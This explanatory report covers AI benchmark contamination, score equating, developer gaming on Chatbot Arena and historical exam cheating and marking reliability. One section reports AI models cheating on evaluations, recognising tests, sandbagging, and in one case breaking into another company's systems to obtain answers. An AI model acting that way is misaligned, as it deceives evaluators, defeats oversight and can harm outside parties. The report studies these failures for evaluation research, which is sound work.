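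With encrypted release, benchmark developers publish the items in a password-protected file and put the password beside it. Researchers can open the file, but a crawler will normally collect only unreadable text. OpenAI recommends password protection, and it takes little effort, but it prevents only accidental contamination and no longer protects the items once someone posts an unlocked copy.

Regularly renewing test items keeps them new at the time of the test, but writing good ones takes a lot of work. For LiveBrowseComp, three people tried to solve each question, and the team dropped any question that at least one of them solved within 30 minutes. The protection against contamination is also temporary, because a fact that is new this month may be in next year's training data. New items can also have new faults, as OpenAI found when it replaced SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro.

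A cheaper method is to generate variants of existing problems with a program. For example, the program can take a problem about someone who writes three-page letters to two friends twice a week and change the numbers each time. A model that has memorised the answer "624 pages a year" will fail. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the variants cover only a tiny part of school arithmetic, and a model that has learned the template can solve them all. Larger numbers may also make some variants harder than others.

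An evaluator can keep items away from the developer by running the model on its own machines. This is straightforward for models that anyone can download, but other developers would have to hand over the model, their most valuable asset. The evaluator also needs enough hardware to run it. To keep an agent from finding answers online, the evaluator can run it in a sealed environment with a fixed library of documents, but the result is then less informative about how the agent performs on the live web.

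### Keeping scores comparable when items change

If the best score on a benchmark was 60% last year and is 65% on this year's version, the models may have improved or the new items may be easier. Kolen (1988) describes the same problem in college admissions, where one student may outscore another only because they took an easier version of the test. Most college testing programmes therefore adjust scores for the difficulty of each version, a process called equating.

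A common method is to include some of the same items, called anchors, in both versions. ACT's *A Comparison of Four Linear Equating Methods* (2013) explains that score differences on the anchors show how much the groups of test-takers differ, and the remaining score difference is due to the versions. Suppose last year's models average 55% on the old version and 55% on its anchors. This year's models average 60% on the new version but 70% on the same anchors. They would probably have scored about 70% on the old version too, so the new one is about 10 points harder. An evaluator can add 10 points to new scores near 60% to compare them with last year's.

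The anchors must represent the whole test and must not leak, but they are the most likely to leak because they stay in use longest. If contamination raised this year's anchor score from 62% to 70%, the new version is actually only 2 points harder, and 8 points of the apparent progress are false. An evaluator can find and remove anchors that have become much easier relative to the others, but this fails if all the anchors leaked together.

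Evaluators can also link versions of a benchmark by running the same models on each. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) connects different sets of items this way, and notes that having every human test-taker answer every item is seldom feasible. An old model kept unchanged cannot have trained on items written later, but it may have trained on the old items, which would make the new version look harder than it is.

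In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 38 benchmarks and 179 models, each with scores on at least four of the benchmarks. They fitted the curve that item response theory uses for single questions, treating each benchmark as one question with its own difficulty. This lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Claude models did better than the curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

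Researchers can also use unchanged models to detect drift in human graders. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes in which people compared two models' answers. For 18 models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.4 points a month, as if the models were getting worse. After the researchers subtracted the trend among pairs of other unchanged models, the rise was only 0.19 points a month.

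## How do developers and models game benchmarks?

Gaming a benchmark means raising a score without a matching rise in the ability the benchmark measures. Developers can do this by training a model towards the test, choosing favourable settings, reporting only good results, or submitting many variants and publishing the best. Models can do it by exploiting the scoring rule or behaving differently when they recognise a test.

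The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart himself wrote, more carefully, that a pattern in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). For benchmarks, the pattern is the correlation between score and ability among models not built for the test. This correlation may weaken once developers choose or train models for their scores, but a targeted score can still carry some information.

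The correlation can weaken because of noise or because the measure is flawed. Every score includes some luck, so a developer who picks the highest of many scores also picks good luck. Fresh test items remove that advantage. A flawed measure is harder to deal with, because if graders favour long answers, a developer can raise a score by lengthening them, and the score will stay high however often the evaluator repeats the test.

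David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call selection on noise "regressional" and list three other types. In the extremal type, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down for very high ones. In the causal type, ability and score have a common cause, and pushing up the score leaves the ability unchanged. In the adversarial type, someone with other aims exploits the measure. A suspiciously high score fits all four types, and Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* that nobody can tell the type from the symptom alone.

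### Training, settings and selective reporting

A developer can train towards a test without using any leaked items. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that some developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench's problems, which has much the same effect as memorising them. This suspicion is hard to confirm without the training data.

Developers can also choose the settings under which a model is tested. Anthropic's safeguards pass some of Fable 5's requests to the older Opus 4.8, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis included those answers in its score. Another evaluator, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a larger effect, in which a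 different adapter (the software between the model and the test) raises a score from 63 to 99. Either score is legitimate if the developer discloses how it was produced. A developer is gaming the benchmark if it chooses the setting after seeing the results or gives competitors a worse one.

Selective reporting can make a model appear better than an equally good competitor. Suppose a developer compares two such models on 20 benchmarks, and the measured lead on each has a standard error of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the five results that most favor its own model, that model will appear to lead by an average of 2.4 points. Some developers do publish unfavorable results. OpenAI's own tables rank GPT-6 Astra fourth of five models on Artificial Analysis's index, and last of those compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

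### The best of many variants

Submitting many variants works the same way. If all the variants are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed,

expected best score = true level + c × SE

where c depends only on the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a standard error of 10 rating points, the best of ten variants should score about 15 points above their true level through luck alone. Going from ten variants to 50 adds only another 7 points. Testing each variant four times as much would halve the gain.

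The variants usually differ in true performance, so part of the gain is real. If their true scores and the noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. The best of ten variants will score about 22 points above the average. About 11 of those points are a real difference, and the other 11 will disappear in a new test.

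### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows how gaming works on a leaderboard that developers care about. It began in 2023, and by June 2026 its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

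Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each model i a strength π:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points, so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 60 of 100. Each lead is worth about 70 points, so A should lead C by about 141 points and win 69% of their votes, even if voters have never compared the two directly. A model with a 15-point lead should win only 52% of the votes, but the lead can make a large difference to its rank.

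The calculation assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample. Singh and colleagues argued in April 2025 that private testing broke this assumption. Arena let developers test anonymous variants, see the results, and publish a score only for the model they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March, and none from academic laboratories. These counts are estimates, since the team identified private models partly by prompting them to name their developer, a method that TechCrunch noted isn't foolproof. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on Arena.

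To test the effect, the team submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer who can see both scores will still publish the higher one. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

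The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing can raise a score. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in the body of the paper. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers put into the simulation, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula supports Arena's estimate. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 should gain about 14 points, or somewhat less if some votes are ties.

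Arena said that anything more than a small gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. That depends on what "better" means, as Llama 4 showed. In April 2025 Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first assumed this was the released model, then noticed that the announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version".

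Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please human voters. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not expressly forbid this at the time. The released version later ranked below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

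Luck cannot explain a difference of 30 places. If the standard error is 10 points, the best of 27 equally good variants will gain about 20 points by chance, and a gap of that size corresponded to about five places in the Aya-Vision tests. Voters really did prefer the experimental model, as its rating indicated, but that rating was poor evidence about the model people could download.

Developers also learn from the prompts that Arena sends them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, partly because some of their models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles. Models from Reka, a small company, appeared in at most 3.3%. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. It also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. But the paper's figures for fully open-source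 models (8.9%) and other downloadable ones (29.7%) add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which models to call open.

Old Arena prompts are useful for training because people ask the same things again. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To test how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data and compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Arena objected that an AI grader, not people, had judged the answers. ArenaHard's rankings correlate very strongly with Arena's, but the experiment doesn't show how many Arena rating points the data would add.

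According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has marked the score of a model that was privately tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the rating still includes the old votes, an equal number of new ones will only halve the advantage from luck in the old votes. Arena now also removes votes from people with anomalous voting patterns.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, provides a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena officially listed 47 as retired. A developer that wants a listing shortly before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. But developers may still test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and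 colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many private variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three, but the policy includes neither rule.

### When models exploit the scoring rule

A model can also raise its score without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answers or exploiting a bug in the scoring program. Evaluators call this cheating, a term that describes what the model did and need not imply anything about its motives. Cheating breaks the scoring step in Kane's chain of inferences, because a pass no longer means that the model completed the task.

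METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it can complete half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
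| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

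AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber tests had attempted it. It checked five models, with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives the institute's cheating rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates don't show how much cheating raised the scores. METR thinks the prompt and the wording of the task affect how often models cheat, which makes it risky to compare rates from different evaluators.

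The cheating rate among successful runs is more useful for correcting a score. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. At that rate, a model that scored 60% on a benchmark with no check for cheating would have solved only about 50% of the tasks without cheating.

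Evaluators can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model. When the institute asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so evaluators have to monitor what models do.

Models can also select on noise, as developers do with best-of-many submission. *Reward Hacking*, by hugobowne, summarises a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview in which the model kept rerunning the same code to try to get a "lucky measurement". Anthropic had people check every run that got the maximum score.

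Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards broke into another company's systems to get the answers. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

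### When models recognise a test

The same system card says that readers should interpret the lack of failures alongside evidence that the model can recognise tests. Recognition matters more when a test measures a tendency, such as willingness to deceive, because the evaluator wants to know what the model does when it isn't being tested. It is less of a problem in tests of ability, since people also know when they are sitting an exam, and the main risk there is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly.

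Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of comparable real situations, but recognises 80% of the test scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The test will show a misbehaviour rate of 2%. More scenarios of the same kind will make that figure more precise but no closer to 10%.

Anthropic left the full results of a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, out of the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's responses often mentioned that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). The scenarios were variations on only three stories, and Anthropic suspected that the model recognised them even when its responses didn't mention a test.

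In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Digital Applied (2026) reports that about 24% of Fable 5's training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader exploitation showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% involved active exploitation. These environments are not typical of ordinary use, so the figures don't estimate how often Fable 5 behaves this way for customers.

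A model that tries to game a test can misunderstand it. Forkast reports that in one sandbagging test by the evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples about what the test measured, so its strategies were ineffective. An evaluator who finds that a model has recognised a test can't assume that the score is too favourable, and can't correct it by a fixed amount.

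### When training towards a test is ordinary learning

Developers can reply that training towards a good test is simply learning, and this is often true. A rule against practice would therefore penalise useful training along with gaming. Cronbach and Meehl's rule about coaching suggests that the training was ordinary learning if the gain also appears on an independent measure of the same construct.

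The second measure has to cover the same construct as the first. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the most Arena data did far better on ArenaHard, but its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. They inferred that the gain was narrow. However, MMLU tests academic knowledge, and a model can become much better at answering ordinary users without gaining more of that knowledge. Blind comparisons by people who don't use Arena, with prompts from their own work, would have been a better check.

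It also has to use an independent method, because a shared grader's bias would raise both scores. For software, a developer could compare a model's gain on a benchmark with the share of its code changes that maintainers of unrelated projects accept.

Often only part of a benchmark gain will carry over to an independent measure. If training raises a model's benchmark score by one standard deviation of models' scores, and its score on the independent measure by 0.7 standard deviations, most of the improvement is probably real. A small independent test may miss a real gain, so finding no significant gain does not prove gaming. Once developers also train for the independent measure, it is no longer independent, and the evaluator needs another.

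## What did examination systems learn about cheating, marking and teaching to the test?

Examiners faced most of these problems centuries before language models existed. Imperial China chose many of its officials by written examination for about 1,300 years, and candidates had so much to gain that they tried nearly every way of cheating. The better evidence on unreliable marking and on how rewards and penalties affect teaching comes from Britain and the United States.

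### The imperial examinations

Early examiners could see whose work they were marking. According to *The World of Chinese*, candidates in the Tang dynasty (618–907) often sent essays or poems to well-known writers who were likely to become examiners. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), officials replaced the names on scripts with numbers, and clerks recopied each script so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* explains that the emperors mainly wanted good officials and could accept missing some talented people. The candidates cared more about fairness, and hidden names reassured them that examiners weren't favouring friends.

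The government also locked examiners inside the examination compound until they had finished marking, which made it harder for candidates to bribe them or learn the questions early. Two examiners marked each script separately and a third settled any disagreement, so one examiner could not pass a favoured candidate alone.

Candidates found ways around these safeguards. A candidate could agree with an examiner to use a certain phrase at a certain point in the essay, and the phrase would survive the recopying. Others bribed the clerks or paid a better scholar to sit the examination for them. Recopying also introduced mistakes, so more clerks had to check the copies against the originals. By the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), the compound in Nanjing had more than 20,000 cells, where candidates wrote alone after guards had searched them. The searches didn't catch everything. The Hong Kong Government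 describes a cheat's linen vest from the period that hid 62 essays totalling more than 40,000 characters.

Even honest marking could produce results that people rejected. In 1397 all 51 successful candidates came from the south, and northerners accused the examiners of prejudice or bribery. The emperor ordered 12 officials to review the scripts, according to The World of Chinese's *Three famous Chinese imperial examination cheats*. The reviewers upheld the results, but the emperor punished the examiners and passed a second list made up of northerners. Later governments reserved places for each region. Hiding candidates' names can't make up for unequal schooling, even if it stops an examiner from favouring a particular person.

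In the Ming and Qing dynasties, the most important task was the "eight-legged essay", which explained a passage from the Confucian classics in a fixed sequence of sections, some of them in matching pairs. The form gave examiners a common basis for comparing thousands of scripts. It also made the examination predictable. The classics contain a limited number of passages, and candidates could buy and memorise published model essays. Other parts of the examination asked about policy and administration, but examiners tended to give the essays the most weight, so ambitious students spent their years preparing for the essays.

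Later critics blamed the essay for China's cultural stagnation and economic backwardness, though much else was affecting the country. It is easier to defend the narrower complaint that the essay rewarded years of practice at something officials rarely needed. The government dropped the form shortly before it abolished the examinations in 1905.

### How much do examiners disagree?

In Britain, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan recommended in 1854 that the government fill civil service posts by competitive written examination instead of patronage. In 1859, a writer in The Spectator objected that the questions generally required only facts, so a boy who had crammed could answer some that a good general student could not.

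The economist Francis Edgeworth studied how far a result depended on who marked the work. He published data on this in 1888 and 1890, and set out the mathematics in *Problems in Probabilities* (1890). He treated a mark as a measurement with some error. To check that human judgements behave like measurements, he asked 96 people to guess his weight. Their guesses roughly followed a bell curve, and the average was exactly right, at 10 stone 11 pounds (68 kg). By analogy, the true mark for a piece of work is the average that an unlimited number of equally competent examiners would give it. This idea is closely related to the "true score" in classical test theory.

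His largest dataset was 400 English compositions, each marked by two examiners. The typical difference between their marks was 67, or 30% of the average mark of 227. One examiner was consistently about 20 marks more generous than the other, which does no harm if the same person marks every candidate. Removing that constant difference reduced the typical difference to 28%. In other subjects it ranged from 15% for school geometry and history to 25% for classical composition.

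When a candidate sits ten papers, the marking errors partly cancel, so a typical difference of 15% on each paper becomes 15%/√10, or about 5%, of the total. But many candidates have totals close to the pass line. For a real competition in which 171 people applied for 50 clerkships, Edgeworth assumed the lowest rate of disagreement he had observed and calculated that a different, equally competent set of examiners would probably have replaced seven of the 50 successful candidates. Only 17 of them had odds of about 100 to 1 against losing their place. These figures cover only chance in the marking, and candidates might also have done better or worse with different questions or on another day.

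In 1912 the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott gave copies of one English script to 142 teachers, who gave it marks from 50 to 98 out of 100. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, add that marks for a mathematics script varied even more, perhaps because some teachers penalised untidy work.

Philip Hartog, an educationist, and E. C. Rhodes, a statistician, ran the best-known British experiments. They took 15 history scripts from the School Certificate, an examination for secondary pupils, which had all received the same middling mark. Fourteen experienced examiners re-marked them for the usual pay. According to The Spectator's *The Examiners Examined* (1936), the new marks ranged from 21 to 70 out of 96. At least a year later, the same examiners marked clean copies of the same scripts and changed their verdict of fail, pass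 or credit in 92 of 210 cases (44%). One examiner changed eight of 15 verdicts.

Gavin Bone made a good objection in a letter to The Spectator that the examiners may have exaggerated small differences, because they did not know the scripts had equal marks and expected the usual mixture of strong and weak work. This also makes the 44% hard to generalise, since examiners who try to spread out nearly equal scripts will do so partly at random.

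Hartog's replies didn't deal with that point, but he had other evidence. He wrote in The Spectator that when examiners marked honours candidates' university history papers, the correlation between two examiners' marks averaged about 0.45 on three papers and 0.26 on a fourth. In mathematics, by contrast, Hartog and Rhodes found an average of 0.96. Interview boards also disagreed. When two boards interviewed the same civil service candidates, the first board's top choice came 13th with the second board, and the second board's top choice came 11th with the first.

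### What did standardised tests gain and lose?

American testers responded by taking judgement out of the marking. Writing the questions and answer key for a multiple-choice test takes judgement, but after that a clerk or machine always gives the same answers the same mark. Test makers also fixed the instructions and time limits, and tried out questions on large groups to find out how hard each one was. The US Army used such methods to test more than a million recruits in the First World War, and the SAT, a college admissions test, followed in 1926.

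Objective tests were much more reliable than essays, and only part of the gain came from the marking. Meadows and Billington describe a 1951 study in which a team of four markers marked the same children's essays twice, and the two sets of marks correlated at 0.94. When the children wrote another essay a week later, the correlation between the two essays was only 0.69 for a single marker and 0.86 for a team of six. Most of the remaining inconsistency must have come from the children and the topics. Better marking can't reduce that, but more questions can. A multiple-choice test can cover fifty topics in an hour, and British objective tests of that era typically gave correlations of 0.95 or more between two sittings.

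So these tests covered more topics but fewer skills. They couldn't measure how well a pupil organised an argument or judged which evidence mattered. That loss may not show up in the statistics. In several American studies, multiple-choice tests predicted the quality of students' essays better than other essay tests did. But this prediction depends on schools still teaching writing. If pupils start to practise choosing the best of four sentences instead, their scores can rise while their essays get worse.

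Britain relied more on essays and tried to control how examiners marked them. Boards wrote detailed marking guides, trained examiners and adjusted the marks of those who were consistently harsh or lenient. None of this produced uniform marking. American researchers who studied trained judges concluded that they could not be "trained, cajoled or coerced" into equal severity. An examiner's severity can also change during a marking period, which makes a single adjustment less reliable.

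Examiners in England now mark many scripts on screen, and seeded answers, which are used to check their marking, typically make up about 5% of the total, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) by Ofqual, the examinations regulator. Even with these checks, Ofqual's later *Marking consistency metrics an update* estimated that a candidate's chance of receiving the grade senior examiners would have given was 0.96 in one mathematics qualification and 0.52 in one combining English language and literature. The measure is strict because it allows only one correct mark for each answer, although examiners can reasonably differ. Meadows and Billington cite a researcher who considered such inconsistency in English largely inevitable as long as people value that kind of exam.

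### What happens when scores carry rewards and penalties?

Teaching to the test is a more serious problem than inconsistent marking. The psychologist Donald Campbell described it in the 1970s. According to Campbell's law, the more heavily people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more the number distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law covers only the first effect, the damage to the measure. Campbell thought that achievement tests worked well when teachers aimed at general competence, and lost their value once the scores became the goal of teaching.

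Score inflation is a rise in test scores that is larger than the rise in what pupils know. Researchers look for it with an audit test, which covers the same material but which the schools have not prepared for. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports such an audit of third-grade pupils, mostly eight or nine years old, in a large, poor urban district in the United States. Mathematics scores had fallen by about half a school year when the district switched commercial tests, then recovered over the next few years, which looked like rapid progress.

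Koretz and colleagues gave the district's old test to a random sample of classes. The pupils scored about half a school year lower on it than on the current test. Earlier pupils had shown a similar drop when the current test was new. Schools had apparently become better at preparing pupils for the current test and had lost that advantage on the old one.

Pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave other classes an alternative version of the district's own test, also with nothing at stake, and the pupils did much better on it than on the unfamiliar test. Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, raises a different objection in *Source of Lake Wobegon*. The study never identified the district or the tests, so outsiders can't check whether the two tests covered the same material. The researchers had reasonably agreed to keep the names secret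 to get access, but readers therefore largely have to trust their judgement that the tests were comparable.

A public national test avoids this difficulty. In the 1990s Texas reported large gains on its state test, which affected school ratings. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with Texas pupils' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which the federal government gives to samples of pupils without rewarding them or their schools for the results. In fourth-grade reading, the gain on the state test between 1994 and 1998 was several times the gain on the national one. On the national test, Texas pupils improved faster than the country as a whole in fourth-grade mathematics, but not in fourth-grade reading or eighth-grade mathematics. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour was shrinking fast on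 the state test but had grown slightly on the national one.

Another team from the same research organisation, RAND, had praised Texas's progress on the national test a few months earlier, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents the two reports as in direct conflict. That conflict matters less for the question of inflation, because Texas could have made real progress and its state scores could still have overstated it. A better objection is that the state test follows the Texas curriculum more closely than the national test does, so good teaching of that curriculum should raise state scores more. This could explain part of the difference, though it is harder to see how it would make a gap shrink on one test and widen on the other.

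Teaching to the test is usually legal, but some teachers changed their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched results from Chicago's elementary schools between 1993 and 2000 for signs of this. They combined two signs of cheating. The first was that a class's scores jumped in one year and fell back the next. The second was a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers to difficult questions, or getting the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. If two pupils guess on six questions with four options each, the chance that all six guesses match is 1 in 4,096. A good teacher can also make scores jump suddenly, but is unlikely to produce both signs.

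Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by staff occurred in at least 4–5% of classes each year. It became more common in low-scoring classes after 1996, when Chicago began holding back pupils and putting schools on probation for poor results. The school district later let them retest more than 100 classes under close supervision. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a grade level on average, while classes that had made large gains without strange answers mostly kept their gains. This retest is the best evidence that the method works, but the method detects only fairly crude cheating. A teacher who allows ten extra minutes or frowns at a wrong answer leaves no strange pattern of answers. The estimated rate also depends partly on how strange a pattern must be to count as cheating.

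### Which methods work for AI benchmarks?

Blind marking is easy to apply to AI benchmarks, since an evaluator can remove the models' names before graders see the answers. But graders can still identify a model. A voter on Arena can ask an anonymous model who developed it, much as a Chinese examiner could look for an agreed phrase. A model's style may also give it away, as handwriting did for candidates. Software can remove the formatting, much as recopying hid handwriting, but this makes sense only when presentation isn't part of what the test measures.

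Double marking and seeded answers also apply to AI benchmarks. *Review of double marking research* reports strong evidence from the 1940s to the 1980s that two markers are more reliable than one. However, human graders may need new training, because models often don't write the way graders expect students to. Meadows and Billington describe a study in which raters agreed closely about students' essays but disagreed sharply about essays by professional writers, who didn't write as the raters expected students to.

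An AI evaluator can give identical copies of a model a familiar test and an unfamiliar one on the same day, an advantage Edgeworth and Koretz did not have. This makes an audit test such as GSM1k, the newly written counterpart of GSM8k, easier to interpret than the one in the district Koretz studied, although someone still has to write an unfamiliar test of equal difficulty.

Secrecy works less well for AI benchmarks than for school exams. Schools limit leaks by having everyone sit an exam at the same time and writing a new one for the next year. AI models come out all year round, and evaluators reuse items so they can compare models on the same questions. Confining the examiners would do little good, because the questions usually have to pass through the developer's servers.

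Jacob and Levitt's approach partly works for AI benchmarks. They could identify strange answers because they had thousands of ordinary classes for comparison. A model may also have an unusual pattern of strengths for innocent reasons. But an evaluator can look for success on items that no honest candidate should pass. GPT-5.2's solutions to 31 almost impossible problems in SWE-bench Verified were such a clue.

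Calibrating items is harder still. If 1,000 pupils try a question and half get it right, the standard error of its difficulty is 1.6 percentage points. With 50 models it is 7.1 points, even if the models are unrelated. Running each model a hundred times barely helps, because it only gives more information about the same 50 models. An exam board that discovers a leak can often replace the question with another of known difficulty, whereas an AI evaluator may have to use a new item for some time before learning how hard it is.

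## Who has overseen the examiners?

An exam board can set easy exams, leak questions or mark carelessly, and candidates can seldom tell. In England, several boards compete under a public regulator. The United States has left its best-known college admissions test to private nonprofits. In many professions, an outside body accredits the organisations that certify practitioners.

### Competing boards in England

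Pupils in England take GCSEs at about 16 and A-levels at about 18, and their schools can usually choose which exam board to use. Official bodies have supervised the boards since 1917, according to *A Recent History of Regulatory Perspectives on Inter-Subject Comparability in England* (Newton, 2015). The current regulator, Ofqual, dates from 2010. An organisation needs Ofqual's recognition to offer regulated qualifications, and 247 currently have it. Ofqual can impose special conditions or fines, or withdraw recognition.

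The government publishes schools' results, so a school has reason to choose the exam in which its pupils will get the highest grades. An exam board that wants more customers then has reason to make its exam easier, which critics call a race to the bottom.

There is better evidence that exam boards had an incentive to compete by lowering standards than that they did so. Frontier Economics' *Understanding awarding organisations’ commercial behaviour* (2015), a report for Ofqual, drew on interviews with five schools and the four boards that offered these exams. Heads of subject usually chose a board for the quality of its syllabus and paid little attention to price. They seldom switched unless a board made a serious mistake or the syllabus was changing anyway, because switching meant new textbooks and lessons. Frontier Economics found no clear sign of a race to the bottom, but concluded that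 it would remain a risk as long as schools were under pressure from rankings. The interviews may have missed some demand for easier exams, since few teachers would tell an interviewer that they were looking for one.

In *Changing boards*, Malacova and Bell studied 465 schools and colleges that changed their GCSE English exam between 2000 and 2003, and 4,015 that did not. They found too little evidence to conclude that schools moved to exams they thought were easier, or that their results improved more after a move. The study comes from Cambridge Assessment, which owns the exam board OCR and so had an interest in the result.

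Some evidence points the other way. Schools Week quotes a head teacher who said that a network of schools had promoted mass entry for an alternative English exam because people believed a C was easier to get in it. Tes' *Boards are accused of easy options* describes an earlier experiment in which 400 pupils sat mathematics papers from two boards on the same day, and a third did better on one than on the other. The professor who ran it called the results "quite damning". But even two equally hard papers will give some pupils different results, because they ask different questions. The results would be more damning if nearly all of that third had done better on the same board's paper.

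### Paid seminars and the 2012 inquiry

The boards also ran paid seminars at which examiners advised teachers. In December 2011 The Daily Telegraph sent undercover reporters to some of them and accused examiners of revealing the content of future papers. Glenys Stacey, then the head of Ofqual, later told the House of Commons Education Committee that an examiner for the board WJEC had given advance notice of a live question in GCSE information technology. The head of OCR defended seminars in general, arguing that a select few used to have the inside track and that now every teacher could learn about the exams (Cambridge Assessment, 2012). His argument is a fair defence of explaining how marking works, but it doesn't justify revealing questions to the teachers who happen to attend.

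The House of Commons Education Committee was already investigating the exam boards. In July 2012 it concluded that competition put significant pressure on standards (*Stop exam boards fighting to offer the easiest exam*, 2012). It was most worried about content, since a board could win customers with a thinner syllabus. BBC News' *Exams need 'fundamental reform', MPs say* noted that the Committee's report had little tangible evidence of a race to the bottom.

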